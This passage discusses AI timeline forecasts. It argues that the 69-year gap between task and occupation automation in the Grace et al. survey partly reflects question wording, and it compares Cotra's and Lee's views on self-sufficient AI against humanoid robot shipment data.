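People sometimes use the AI Impacts survey to show how much longer physical work will take to automate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the results. The survey asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task (human-level machine intelligence) and others when machines would be able to do every occupation (full automation of labour). The median answers were 69 years apart. In the previous year's survey they were 2060 and 2164, so both dates had become much earlier.

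But both questions included physical work and were about what would be possible, rather than what companies would adopt. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come very close. The wording may have influenced the answers. Researchers who got the occupation question had first considered particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, which may have made them think of practical obstacles. We can't tell from the survey whether that happened, so the 69-year gap is poor evidence about how long robots will lag behind cognition.

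Cotra and Lee are easier to compare because they discussed the same milestone, self-sufficient AI. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of reaching it within 20 years, and a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen. They disagree mainly about how soon robots will become durable, cheap and easy to repair, and about whether AI could find a faster route.

That makes their disagreement easier to test. Lee says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. Humanoid shipments almost quadrupled in the year to the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research, but most of those robots were performing, collecting data or helping with research. A similar rise in robots that companies bought to do ordinary work would be much stronger evidence against his view.
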